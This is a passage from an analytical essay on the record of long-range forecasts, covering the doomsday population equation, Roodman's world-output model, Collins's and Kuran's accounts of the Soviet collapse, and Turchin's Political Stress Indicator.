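For thirty years, this was a good forecast. In 1990 the curve was about 5 percent too low, and by 2000 it was more than 10 percent too high. Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), also by MacEachern, dates the failure to around 1993, when population began to fall behind the forecast. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, likewise found that the formula worked until the 1990s. The error then grew very quickly. Shendruk calculates that, under the formula, population should have been doubling every six months by the end of 2025. On 13 October 2026, the curve stood at about 2 trillion. DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the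 world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) gave the actual figure that day as around 8.3 billion.

The error became visible in the 1990s, but the relationship had broken down long before. Roodman notes that population growth peaked in 1968, at 2.1 percent a year. The curve required only 1.7 percent that year, and population was already above it. Growth then slowed, while the curve's growth rate kept rising and passed 2.1 percent in about 1980. Because population had started out above the curve, it did not fall below it until about 1994. For a quarter of a century, a forecaster who compared only the totals would have thought the forecast was doing fine.

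The physicists Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, also date the change to around 1970. Their equation makes the growth rate an exponential function of population, with a parameter that is positive when growth speeds up and negative when it slows. They fit a value of 0.072 to the years before the change and −0.032 to the years since. If the earlier value had continued to apply, the population in their model could have become infinite as early as 2053.

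They present the equation as the most general model of population growth, but it describes the change of regime only because they switch the parameter by hand. A forecaster in 1965 could not have used it to predict that the sign was about to change. Their curve for the years since 1970 is also a poor forecast. It reaches about 74 billion people in 2260, which they call unsustainable, while demographers expect the population to peak this century.

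The doomsday equation left out the falling birth rate. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is right about the equation but slightly unfair to the paper, which did call for smaller families. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to Mapping Ignorance, so the cut that the paper called for has happened. Some governments, most notably China's, used coercion, but birth rates also fell steeply in many countries that did not. The woman in Wolfville had named the cause that mattered. One letter is little evidence of how well theories forecast in general, but no analysis of the 24 population estimates would have produced her answer.

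It is debatable whether von Foerster's paper should count as a failed forecast. The economist Javier Birchenall revisited it in autumn 2026 in "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark", published in *Science*, where the original had appeared. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, says Birchenall covers the paper's modelling innovation, early successes and ultimate failure but misses that it was tongue-in-cheek. Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who discussed the paper with von Foerster, thinks its larger point is that induction from past data fails when a system can adapt and regulate itself.

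The text supports him only in part. The subtitle says only that population will approach infinity if it grows as it has for two thousand years, and Gibbs reports that MacEachern doesn't think the authors believed in their date either. But they also wrote that people would have to build the people-stat deliberately and that this would be extraordinarily difficult. They did not predict that growth would soon regulate itself. It seems fairest to read the paper as a warning about what would follow from unchanged behaviour. It was right that growth had to change before 2027, but nothing in it suggested that the change was less than ten years away.

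Forecasters can always move the predicted date. Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference* announced a Vienna meeting for the predicted day and listed "the necessity of shifting the doomsday from time to time" among its topics.

### Roodman's model of world output

Population growth has halved since 1968, but economic growth has slowed less, so von Foerster may have fitted the right kind of curve to the wrong quantity. David Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tested this on gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He preferred output to population because he thought it was a better measure of humanity's capacity to innovate.

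His series begins in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people each producing $400, a subsistence income, for a total output of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. A hyperbolic curve fits the series closely, and on that curve output reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. Those two figures imply a *k* of about 0.56, so the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold.

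A smooth curve leaves out plagues, wars and depressions, so Roodman built a stochastic version in which random shocks continuously hit output and have lasting effects. Unlike in the random walk with drift, a bad year also slows later growth, because a smaller economy grows more slowly, and a good year speeds it up. When he simulated history from 10,000 BCE, output reached infinity by 3000 BCE in one of the first twenty paths, but in others it was still finite in 5000 CE.

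Roodman had hoped that adding chance to his model would make infinite output possible without making it inevitable, but in the model the chance that output never explodes is only 1 in 10⁶⁹. Across simulations that start from 2019, the median year of explosion is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way.

No forecast of human affairs deserves that much confidence. The confidence is so high because, as a footnote explains, the simulations include the randomness of history and the uncertainty in the fitted parameters, but not doubt about whether the equation has the right structure. If there is even a 10 percent chance that the equation no longer describes the world, the 10⁶⁹ figure is almost uninformative. Von Foerster's 5.5-year margin of error left out the same doubt.

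Roodman also devised a good test of his model. He fitted it only to data through 1700, simulated many paths from there to 1820, and found that actual output in 1820 fell at the 95th percentile of those paths. He then did the same for other dates, fourteen in all. If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, with no pattern from one date to the next. Instead, 1820, 1870 and 1913 all came out above the 90th percentile, even though the model was fitted to all the earlier data each time. The chance of getting three consecutive percentiles above 90 somewhere among fourteen dates is roughly 1 in 100. The four percentiles since 1990 were all low.

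The industrial revolution was a bigger break than the model allows for, and recent growth has been slower and steadier than it predicts. The recent slowness matters more for the forecast. In the model, the economy's growth rate depends on its size, and on the smooth curve growth should have reached about 6.4 percent a year by 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of 3.7 percent a year. Restarting the same curve from 3.7 percent moves the explosion from 2047 to the late 2060s, a shift larger than the whole margin of error.

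### From explosion to collapse

Roodman argues that ordinary growth economics produces the curve under one change of assumption, so the curve is more than an exercise in fitting. In his example, an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, investment adds one unit to each input. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. The economy now has four times the output to invest, so each input gains four units in the next generation and rises from 2 to 6. The inputs have tripled, so output rises ninefold, to 36, compared with a fourfold rise in the previous generation.

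If technology had stayed at one unit, output would have doubled each generation. In the standard model, which earned Robert Solow a Nobel prize, growth doesn't explode because technology improves at a steady rate for reasons outside the model. This assumption fits the past century in rich countries fairly well, but it implies that a society's wealth doesn't affect how fast it innovates. That is hard to believe of countries that spend more on research as they get richer.

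Roodman then added natural resources to his model, which sunlight slowly replenishes and economic activity uses up. At first, their build-up brings the explosion forward by a thousand years. Once output takes off, it uses up resources faster than they recover, and output collapses as they decline.

He does not offer this as a forecast. The model fixes the rate at which output damages the environment, so nobody in it switches to cleaner energy when resources run short. But it shows how much the outcome depends on which inputs a modeller includes. Adding one input that hardly matters for most of history reverses the outcome, and both versions resemble the historical data, so the data give little help in choosing between them.

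### Weak data, separate phases and a broken loop

The ancient figures are unreliable. Von Foerster's curve gives about 95 million people at the time of Christ, while modern estimates run from about 170 million to 300 million or more. Roodman's economic series has the same weakness. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so its output figures before then are mostly population multiplied by a constant. Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed drafts of Davidson's report, argued in 2020 that the early numbers are too close to guesswork to show steady acceleration. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled the most widely used population series, jokingly admitted that they had occasionally made numbers up.

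Some acceleration remains despite this objection. Population grew from about 4 million in 10,000 BCE to about 600 million in 1700, an average of 0.04 percent a year. If the starting figure were wrong by a factor of four in either direction, the average would still be between 0.03 and 0.06 percent, far below any rate in the twentieth century. But we can't tell from these averages whether growth sped up gradually, as a hyperbolic forecast requires.

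Robin Hanson offered a rival description in 2000, finding that a long series of world output fits a sequence of exponential phases: hunting, then farming, then industry. Output doubled every couple of hundred thousand years in the first phase and about every 900 years in the second, and each phase grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. On this account, the growth rate hardly changes within a phase, so a smooth curve through the whole series would make two abrupt jumps look like continuous acceleration.

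McEvedy and Jones's figures fit this description rather well. They put world population at about 5 million in 5000 BCE, 170 million at the time of Christ and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, population doubled about every 980 years in the first period and every 1,130 years in the second, so growth did not accelerate over 6,500 years of farming. The numbers are so rough that other start and end dates would give different answers. But a jump to a new phase would also produce the run of surprises in Roodman's test that begins in 1820.

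The choice between the two descriptions matters to a forecaster because a hyperbolic curve gives a date. Hanson's phases give a possible size for the next jump, with output doubling in days or weeks, but little indication of when it might come, or whether it will. Hanson thought that his pattern weakly suggested a new phase within a century. The pattern contains only two transitions, so it is weak evidence.

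Davidson accepts that growth accelerated in the past but argues that the mechanism has since stopped working. It depended on a loop in which more ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. From about 1880, people in the richest countries had fewer children as they became better off, so extra output no longer led to extra people. On this account, growth should have stopped accelerating soon afterwards, and output per person in the leading economies has indeed grown at about 2 percent a year ever since.

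The models that economists use to explain this steady growth are called semi-endogenous. In them, research produces technology, but each further 1 percent improvement takes more research than the last. A common version is

d*A*/d*t* = *cLA*^*φ*

where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, *c* is a constant, and *φ* is less than 1. If the number of researchers grows at a rate *n*, technology settles into growth at *n*/(1 − *φ*). Suppose that *φ* is −1 and the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year. Technology then improves by 2 percent a year. If growth in the number of researchers drops to 1 percent, technological growth eventually falls to half a percent. With population heading for a peak, this model points to a gradual slowdown.

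The same equation also explains the earlier acceleration. If better technology supports more people, *L* rises along with *A*, and growth becomes hyperbolic again once *L* rises fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. The semi-endogenous account has an advantage over Roodman's curve because it can explain both the acceleration before 1880 and the steady growth after it, and it includes the event that separates them.

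Davidson thinks growth could accelerate again if AI systems could do research and most other work. Output could then pay for more AI systems, much as it once fed more people, and those systems would raise output further. He judges growth above 30 percent a year by 2100 plausible but far from certain, and finds stagnation highly plausible too. By contrast, the economists in the most thorough survey he could find all put at least a 90 percent chance on average growth in output per person staying below 5 percent a year up to 2100. They had seen only twentieth-century data beforehand, though, and nobody had asked them about extreme outcomes.

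Even if Davidson is right about AI, that does not support the 2047 date, because Roodman's model assumes that the feedback loop has been running all along. The model might suggest how growth would behave after machines had restarted the loop, but it cannot be used to predict when they will.

### Instability without a date

Roodman does not defend the date either. He suggests that an infinity in a model may mean that the model becomes inaccurate outside a certain range, where a factor it could once safely ignore begins to matter. For instance, new inventions take time to spread, and adding that delay alone to the model is enough to make its projected output enormous instead of infinite. He quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who interpret a singularity in a fitted curve as a sign that a change of regime is approaching.

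If a curve reaches infinity in a certain year, a forecaster can infer that the relationship behind it has to break before then. The break can come much earlier, and for population it came more than fifty years early. The curve also doesn't show whether growth will level off, jump to a new phase or collapse.

Roodman concludes that the human trajectory is unstable. When he let every input in his models both affect output and respond to it, the system either exploded or decayed, and he got steady growth only by fixing something from outside the model. If long-run patterns continue, he expects another economic explosion of some kind, most plausibly through AI, but he thinks output might also plunge, or spike and then plunge. He says he does not know whether most technological advance lies behind us or ahead.

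## Theories of history as forecasting tools, and the Soviet collapse

Von Foerster's population equation did not predict that growth was about to slow, which is one reason to prefer theories to extrapolated curves. The data before a turning point look much the same as data from a trend that will continue, so anticipating the turn requires knowing what is driving the trend.

Around 1960, for example, the American sociologist C. Wright Mills compared a Soviet growth rate of 6 percent a year with an American rate of 3 percent, and predicted that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one in a decade or two. At those rates, it would have had to start at 56 percent of the American economy's size to catch up in twenty years. But countries that are just industrializing often grow very fast for a while, because they start from a small base, and then slow down. By the late 1970s the Soviet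 economy was growing more slowly than the American one. China later grew at 10 to 15 percent a year before its growth also slowed. A forecaster who understood this pattern would have expected the Soviet slowdown but would not have known when it would happen.

But Mills also had a theory. He credited the fast growth to central planning, which he thought would spare the Soviets the recessions of capitalist economies, and this made him more confident in a trend he ought to have doubted. A theory helps only if it is right about the causes, and a forecaster can rarely be sure of that beforehand.

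### Stages

Auguste Comte, the French philosopher who named sociology, was one of the early sociologists who believed in inevitable stages. He thought that people first explained the world by gods, then by abstract principles and finally by science. He associated the first stage with military societies and the last with industrial ones. In 1842 he announced that serious and lasting war was about to disappear among the most advanced nations. France went to war with Russia in 1854, Austria in 1859 and Prussia in 1870, and the two world wars followed. Because the great powers have mostly avoided fighting one another since 1945, a defender could argue that Comte was right but a century early. His theory leaves room for this defence because it gives the order of the stages but not their length.

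Karl Marx defined his stages of history by how a society produces things. In his theory, capitalism replaces feudalism and, as industry grows, creates a large class of workers who eventually overthrow it. Revolution should therefore come first where industry is most advanced. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, points out that on the best-known version of the theory, Europe's early industrializers should all have had communist revolutions by the early twentieth century. But the first successful one came in Russia, where most people were still peasants.

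Marx and Friedrich Engels also made a short-term forecast. In the *Communist Manifesto*, published in February 1848, they wrote that Germany was on the eve of a middle-class revolution and that a workers' revolution would follow immediately. Many people could see the first revolution coming, and it broke out in the German states within weeks, but it had failed by the summer of 1849. The workers' revolution, which Marx and Engels had derived from their theory, did not come.

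Popper rejected the idea that history follows laws of this kind. But even a forecaster who accepts them needs to know how long each stage lasts, and neither Comte nor Marx had a way to work that out.

### Cycles

Cycle theories seem to solve this problem, because a historian can measure the length of a completed cycle. In *The Decline of the West*, whose first volume appeared in 1918, the German writer Oswald Spengler argued that each great culture lives for about a thousand years and ages like an organism. He called two figures "contemporary" if they came at the same point in their cultures' lives, as he thought Alexander and Napoleon did. A forecaster could then predict what would happen next in a culture by looking up what happened after the same point in an older one.

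Spengler used his theory to forecast the future of mathematics. Greek mathematics, he thought, had ended in clever detailed work at Alexandria, and Western mathematics had reached the same point, so the age of great mathematicians was over. Within twenty years, Emmy Noether had rebuilt much of algebra, Kurt Gödel had proved his incompleteness theorems, and Alan Turing had worked out what a machine can compute. Spengler's best-known political forecast was that strongmen would take over from parliaments and money between 2000 and 2200. Most of that period is still ahead, and the forecast is vague enough that readers in 2200 will probably disagree about whether it came true.

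The British historian Arnold Toynbee compared more than twenty civilizations and rejected Spengler's claim that they have fixed lifespans. He argued that a civilization grows while a creative minority finds answers to its problems and breaks down when that minority stops finding them. A long period of wars follows, until one power unites the whole civilization, as Rome did. Shortly after the Second World War, Toynbee expected the world to unite politically before long, by agreement or by force. This has not happened, and the United Nations has grown from 51 member states at its founding to 193.

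A cycle theorist can also be right. In 1978 the economist Ravi Batra published *The Downfall of Capitalism and Communism*, based on an Indian thinker's doctrine that warriors, intellectuals and acquirers of wealth take turns leading society. Communism then fell in Eastern Europe, and a second edition came out in 1990 with the subtitle *Can Capitalism Be Saved?* Capitalism has survived, though the same doctrine predicted its fall, and few people would accept the doctrine just because its forecast about communism succeeded.

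### Collins's geopolitical theory

Sociology began with large-scale theories such as Comte's and Marx's, then turned to narrower questions in the twentieth century. *The Historical Macrosociology* (Rozov 2009) dates the revival of work on large and long processes to the 1970s. Much of this work deals with one kind of process at a time, such as revolution or state collapse. Jack Goldstone and Peter Turchin, for example, developed a theory of how unrest builds up. Such theories apply wherever certain conditions hold and don't require history as a whole to have a direction.

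The American sociologist Randall Collins put together a theory of this kind in the late 1970s, after studying how state borders had moved over the past three thousand years. It has five principles:

1. States with more people and resources expand at the expense of smaller and poorer ones, and their advantage accumulates.
2. States on the edge of a densely settled region tend to expand, while those in the middle, which can face enemies on several sides, tend to break up.
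3. Over time, these processes leave two large powers or alliances facing each other. Each round takes 30 to 50 years.
4. The confrontation ends in victory for one side, or in a stalemate so costly that other powers rise.
5. A state that expands too far from its economic base uses up its resources in moving and supplying its forces. It begins to lose distant wars even to weak opponents. Defeat and expense then discredit the government at home, which can lead to revolution.

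Collins applied these principles to the Soviet Union in 1980. The United States, Western Europe, Japan and China together had far more people and output than it did. Russia had spent centuries expanding from the edge of Europe into thinly settled land, but had gone so far that it no longer had an edge position. In *Two forecasts by Randall Collins*, Tsirel (2017) summarizes Collins as arguing that the Soviet Union could not protect its overlong border. Collins forecast that it would collapse in the next 30 to 50 years. Tsirel adds that the Americans who first heard this were more inclined to expect to lose the Cold War than to win it, so Collins was not repeating a common view.

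The Soviet Union lost its Eastern European allies in 1989 and broke up in 1991. Whether Collins got the date right depends on how one reads "in the next 30 to 50 years". If it means between 2010 and 2030, the collapse came about twenty years too soon, and the forecast fails even under Mullins's lenient rule, which allows no date before 2001. If it means at any time before 2030, Collins was right, but a forecast with a fifty-year window could easily come true by chance. If any empire had a 1 percent chance of breaking up in a given year, it would have a 39 percent chance of doing so within fifty years.

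In a 1995 symposium on prediction in the *American Journal of Sociology*, Collins argued that sociologists can predict large political events if they have the right theory and accurate data, and he used his forecast as the main evidence. In a message to an academic mailing list that year, Tiryakian (1995), in *Re: collapse*, suggested that anyone who checked Collins's writings from before 1990 might question how much of a prediction he had made. Sanderson (1995), in *re: collapse*, replied that Collins had indeed predicted the collapse, in an essay written around 1980 and published, as far as he knew, in a book of 1986. Collins therefore seems to have made the forecast beforehand, but Sanderson added that its success might have been luck, because he was not convinced by Collins's explanation.

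Tsirel isn't convinced by it either. He accepts that Collins described an important part of what happened but thinks that falling behind capitalist countries economically mattered more. Marxist theory required the socialist countries to win that contest, so falling behind undermined the Soviet system's claim to rule. If he is right, Collins's prediction was correct partly for the wrong reasons. The two explanations overlap, since an army that costs too much also slows an economy, but they would lead to different forecasts for a country with a failing economy and modest military commitments.

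Another weakness of Collins's theory is that forecasters can't use its five principles to predict when leaders will retreat from overextension. In 1970 the United States was fighting a long and expensive war on the far side of the world and supplying much of it by air. The fifth principle describes that situation well, so a theorist could reasonably have forecast American decline. Instead the United States left Vietnam in 1973 and avoided long occupations until 2001. The Soviet Union, also overextended, invaded Afghanistan at the end of 1979 and fought there for nine years. The last of the philosopher Daniel Little's four reasons for distrusting large historical predictions, which he sets out at Understanding Society, is that people can see a danger and act to avoid it. To forecast the Soviet collapse from overextension, Collins had to assume that Soviet leaders would not retreat in time.

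### Kuran's argument for permanent surprise

Kuran (1995), in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, took the opposite side in the symposium. He argued that revolutions will keep surprising people because citizens hide what they think of their governments. He called this preference falsification, which means expressing one preference in public while holding another in private.

He had considerable evidence that revolutions surprise even the people with most at stake. His 1989 paper describes a CIA study from September 1977 that judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure. The Shah left the country 16 months later. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who would replace him, told close associates that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. As late as December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would accept him when his French visa ran out. Lenin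 said in Switzerland at the start of 1917 that his generation would be dead before the revolution came. The British ambassador in Petrograd reported "some disorders" but "nothing serious" three days before the Russian monarchy fell.

In Kuran's model, a person chooses a public position *y* to get the most from

*V* = *R*(*y*) + *N*(*y*, *x*)

where *x* is the person's private preference. *R* is the reward from being known to hold the position, and it grows with the number of other people who hold it publicly. *N* is the satisfaction of being honest, and it is greatest when *y* equals *x*. The benefits of a better government do not appear in the formula, because one person's support has almost no effect on who governs. Someone who hates the regime will therefore still praise it if few others are speaking out.

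Each person therefore has a threshold, the share of the population that must already be protesting before he or she will join in. In a 1991 paper on Eastern Europe, Kuran used a society of ten people to show how protest can spread depending on these thresholds. The first two rows of the table give his example. The third describes a much angrier society in which protest does not spread.

| Thresholds (percent) | Average | Protesters |
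|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 1 |
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 46 | 9 |
| 0, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 100 | 26 | 1 |

In the first society, the person with a threshold of 0 protests alone, because nobody else will join until 20 percent are protesting and one person is only 10 percent. In the second society, one person's threshold has dropped from 20 to 10, perhaps after a bad encounter with the police. That person joins, which makes 20 percent. The next person has a threshold of 20 and joins too, which makes 30, and so on until everyone is protesting except the loyalist, whose threshold is 100.

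The average threshold fell by one point, and the government lost nearly all its public support. In the third society the average is 21 points lower than in the first, but still only one person protests. A forecaster who could measure the general level of discontent, which is already hard, would rank the third society as the most likely to revolt. A forecaster who knew every threshold in the first society except one, and thought that one was equally likely to be 10 or 20, could only give even odds of a revolt.

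Real forecasters know far less than that, because thresholds are private. People who conceal their dislike of a regime also conceal how close they are to acting on it, and may not know it themselves. Kuran defined revolutionary potential as the size of the shift in support that a revolution would bring, minus the size of the push needed to start it. In one of his examples, if people came to believe that more than 20 percent of the population backed the opposition, everyone would end up backing it, so the potential is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. In another, no push of any size could start a revolution, so the potential is 0. But the government begins with unanimous public support in both societies, and an outside observer could not tell them apart.

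Kuran's paper appeared in the spring of 1989, and the Berlin Wall fell that November. The paper unintentionally illustrates the problem by citing the economist Gordon Tullock's remark that horribly inefficient regimes, such as those in Albania and North Korea, tend to last indefinitely while their elites stay united. Albania's communists lost power within three years, while North Korea's government has outlasted the Soviet Union by decades.

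### How far the threshold argument goes

By 1995 Kuran had turned the argument into a prediction that more revolutionary surprises were inevitable. He said anyone could refute it with a theory that accurately predicted future revolutions, including their timing, but nobody has done so yet. Walters and Howard (2014), in *Explaining the Unexpected*, found that the Arab uprisings of 2011 surprised political scientists much as the revolutions of 1989 had. They don't think scholars should be expected to predict such extraordinary events, but they criticize the discipline for being poorly prepared even to explain them. The French sociologist François Chazel also sees some merit in the unpredictability thesis, because whether people will mobilize is so uncertain.

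Kuran's test is demanding, though. A meteorologist who gives a 70 percent chance of rain has made a useful forecast without naming the minute it will start. Similarly, a theorist might give a regime a 5 percent chance of falling in any year and its neighbours a 1 percent chance. Brier's method could score many such forecasts even if none gave a date.

Private opinion is also less hidden than the model assumes. Communist parties in Eastern Europe ran anonymous opinion surveys and kept the results secret. Researchers who later found the results in party archives saw little change until 1985, then a steep loss of faith in communism. Party leaders had access to the surveys and could have known that their regimes were weakening, but some still misjudged how quickly private discontent could turn into public opposition. So the surveys would have helped a forecaster predict the direction of events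 much more than their timing.

A more technical reply starts from the fact that people are inconsistent. In Kuran's ten-person example, the third society stays quiet because everyone follows a fixed threshold exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let individuals sometimes act by chance. They found that in groups that otherwise could not get started, this randomness can make the outcome more predictable, because the outcome then depends more on how strongly the group wants to act. The effect grows with group size.

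The third society shows why. Suppose that each of the eight people with a threshold of 20 has a 5 percent chance of protesting on impulse on a given day. If even one of them does, the rest will follow, and the chance that at least one does is 34 percent a day. Now suppose that the eight are more contented and have thresholds of 50. At least four of them would have to act on impulse on the same day, and the chance of that is about 1 in 2,700. A forecaster could be fairly confident that the angry society would revolt within a few weeks and that the contented one would not, but could not name the day of the revolt.

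It is uncertain how well this applies to real countries. If discontent reliably led to revolt over the long run, the historical record should show it. But Kuran cites a study by David Snyder and Charles Tilly that found no correlation between discontent and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960. Governments that face angry populations may make protest more dangerous, which raises everybody's threshold again.

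Collins and Kuran disagree less about the Soviet collapse than the symposium might suggest. Collins wrote about pressures that build up over decades, and Kuran about the days or weeks in which a government loses control. Little's comparison with a steel cable fits both accounts. If a cable rated for 90,000 pounds is carrying 120,000, an engineer can say it has a substantial chance of failing, and a higher one if the load increases, without knowing which strand will break first. But the comparison makes Collins's theory look better supported than it was, because engineers have tested many cables, while Collins had only a modest number of past empires and had used them to build the theory.

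### Direction, date and manner

Collins got the direction of change right. The Soviet Union lost its allies and then its own outer republics, and the state that remained was much weaker. He either expected it to last longer than it did or was so loose about the timing that he could hardly be wrong.

The manner of the collapse is harder to judge. The war in Afghanistan drained resources and damaged the government's standing at home, as the fifth principle suggests it would. But the Soviet army still controlled Eastern Europe when the collapse began, and no foreign power had beaten it there. Mikhail Gorbachev started reforms that he hoped would save the system, then declined to use force to keep the allied governments in power. The five principles don't address the role of a reforming leader. Kuran's account, though offered after the fact, does better here, because Gorbachev's policy of openness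 let people admit in public what they had long thought, and each country's revolution made the next one look less dangerous.

Kuran himself gives a reason to be wary of explanations made after the fact. Once a regime has fallen, people feel free to describe their old grievances, and some invent them. A writer can then find support for almost any theory of why the revolution had to happen. Who predicted the revolution is also disputed. The National Interest's *The CIA Vindicated* argues that the CIA foresaw the Soviet collapse, though most people believe it did not.

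This objection doesn't apply to Collins's forecast, because he published it in advance. But he was one of many people who predicted the end of the Soviet Union. Leon Trotsky raised the possibility in 1936. Michel Garder, a French officer born in Russia, wrote in 1965 that the regime would collapse by 1970. The Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik asked in the title of a 1970 book whether the country would survive until 1984, and expected a war with China to bring it down. In 1976 the French scholar Emmanuel Todd predicted that it would fall in ten, twenty or thirty years, partly because infant mortality was rising.

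Todd predicted the timing better than Collins did, so geopolitical theory did not produce the closest forecast. Amalrik was off by only seven years, although he was wrong about the war. Todd's success is perhaps the most useful to learn from, because he relied on a statistic that others could check and that Soviet officials had good reason to hide.

When enough people make forecasts, some will be right by luck. If twenty theorists guess independently, each with a 10 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is about 88 percent. Readers remember the correct forecasts and forget the rest. Few people now recall Garder. The Russian political scientist Igor Panarin predicted in 1998 that the United States might split into six parts by 2010. Nobody cites his forecast as evidence of how well theories of state breakdown predict, but it should be counted along with Collins's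 successful one.

A rough calculation suggests how much that success should count. Suppose the Soviet Union had an 80 percent chance of collapsing within fifty years if Collins's theory was correct, and the 39 percent chance from the earlier example if the theory was worthless. The collapse was then about twice as likely if the theory was correct, so someone who had given the theory a 10 percent chance of being right should now give it about 18 percent. That increase is useful, but much smaller than people tend to feel is justified when they hear that a sociologist foresaw the end of the Soviet Union. The calculation also uses the more generous reading of the time span.

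More forecasts from the same theory would help, but Collins's other well-known forecast came from a different theory. In *Does Capitalism Have a Future?* (2013), written with four colleagues, he argued that rising productivity would leave capitalism unable to employ half or more of the workforce, and that it would then collapse. He considered five ways of keeping people employed and found none adequate. Tsirel calls the underlying theory a truncated version of Marxism. He thinks Collins overlooked work that depends on personal contact, such as medicine, whose share of the American economy rose from 5 to 17.5 percent in fifty years. He also thinks the forecast is better read as a warning than as a prediction. If it fails, that will count against Collins as a forecaster but provide very little evidence about his geopolitical theory.

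## Structural-demographic theory and its forecast for 2010 to 2020

Collins never quantified his five principles, so two people who accept all of them can still disagree about whether a state is overextended. Structural-demographic theory traces unrest to popular hardship, competition among elites and a weakened state. It includes a formula, so anyone with the data can calculate the pressure on a country and check whether unrest follows.

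The theory is also the basis for the best-known recent forecast of unrest. In early 2010 Peter Turchin, an ecologist at the University of Connecticut who had turned to history, wrote in *Nature* that the United States and western Europe would probably experience "growing instability" over the next ten years.

### Pressures and triggers

The American sociologist Jack Goldstone set out the theory in a 1991 book on early modern revolutions. He compared revolutions to earthquakes, in which strain builds up along a fault for decades until a small slip releases it. He called the slow buildup in politics pressures and the sudden events that release it triggers. A Tunisian fruit seller triggered the Arab Spring when he set himself on fire in December 2010, and no theory of society could have predicted who would do this or when. Goldstone's theory is not meant to predict triggers. Much of Kuran's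 argument about surprise therefore stands, but it may still be possible to measure the pressures.

The pressures come from the general population, the elite and the state. In a farming country, a growing population eventually runs short of land. Wages fall, and people who can't find work in the villages, many of them young, move to the cities, where it is easier to organize. Cheap labour makes landowners and employers richer, and more people rise into the elite, until there are too many of them for the available positions. Turchin calls this elite overproduction. Some of those who miss out turn against the government and can lead the discontented poor. The state has a bigger army and bureaucracy to pay for and meets resistance when it raises taxes, so it moves towards bankruptcy. After a long period of civil wars has reduced both the population and the elite, the process starts again. A full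 cycle takes two to three centuries.

People in rich countries no longer starve when the population grows, so Turchin (2012) restated the theory in terms of labour in *Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010*. When births, immigration or jobs moving abroad leave more workers than jobs, wages lag and the elite grows as before. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, on his blog Slate Star Codex, found the theory reasonable for pre-industrial societies but saw many reasons why it shouldn't work for modern America. One is that a modern economy has no way of relieving the pressure as simple as that of a farming society, where an epidemic or a war leaves more land for each survivor.

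### The Political Stress Indicator

Goldstone proposed combining the pressures into a single number, the Political Stress Indicator, written Ψ. The version for the present-day United States comes from Turchin (2013), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*:

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

MMP is Mass Mobilization Potential, EMP is Elite Mobilization Potential, and SFD is State Fiscal Distress. Each is itself a product:

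MMP = *w*⁻¹ × (*N*ᵤᵣᵦ/*N*) × *A*₂₀₋₂₉

EMP = *ε*⁻¹ × *E*/(*sN*)

SFD = (*Y*/*G*) × (1 − *T*)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *w* | Relative wage: a typical worker's wage divided by GDP per person |
| *N*ᵤᵣᵦ/*N* | Share of the population living in cities |
| *A*₂₀₋₂₉ | Share of the population aged 20 to 29 |
| *ε* | Relative elite income: average elite income divided by GDP per person |
| *E*/(*sN*) | Number of elites (*E*) per government job, where *s* is government jobs per person |
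| *Y*/*G* | National debt divided by GDP |
| 1 − *T* | Share of people who distrust the government, where *T* is the share who trust it |

The inverse of *w* appears because low wages should raise the pressure. The inverse of *ε* likewise appears because a low average income among the elite suggests that too many people are competing for the same money.

Multiplying the factors makes Ψ change sharply when they move together. If all three rise by 30 percent, Ψ rises to 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 = 2.2 times its old value, while an average of the three would rise by only 30 percent. This is plausible, since angry workers are more dangerous to a government when they have ambitious leaders and the government can't pay its police. But Turchin assumes multiplication rather than deriving it, and taken literally, the formula implies that a country with no public debt is under no pressure. When he applied it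 to the years before the American Civil War, in which the federal government had no fiscal crisis, he held the third factor constant.

Ψ also has no natural units. Turchin drops constants from the formula because he is interested only in how Ψ changes over time, so a value of 30 means nothing by itself.

Most of the inputs come from official statistics and polls. The elites are harder to count, so Turchin calculates their numbers from wages. With *e* standing for the elites' share of the population,

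d*e*/d*t* = *μ*₀(*w*₀ − *w*)/*w*

Here *w*₀ is the relative wage at which as many people leave the elite as enter it, and *μ*₀ sets how fast people move into or out of the elite. When the relative wage is below *w*₀, the elite grows. Its members divide whatever the workers don't receive, which gives *ε* = (1 − *λw*)/*e*, where *λ* is the share of the population that works, about half.

Suppose that *w* drops from 1 to 0.8, with Turchin's values of *μ*₀ = 0.1 and *w*₀ = 1. MMP immediately rises by 25 percent, but EMP falls by 17 percent because the elites have more to divide, so Ψ initially rises by only 4 percent. If *e* starts at 1 on an index, it then grows by 0.025 a year and reaches 1.5 after twenty years. By then Ψ is 2.3 times its original value, although wages haven't changed since the first year.

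Nearly all of that increase comes from the number of elites, which enters EMP twice, directly and through *ε*. In Turchin's model, the elites' share of the American population roughly tripled after 1980, which multiplies Ψ by about nine if nothing else changes.

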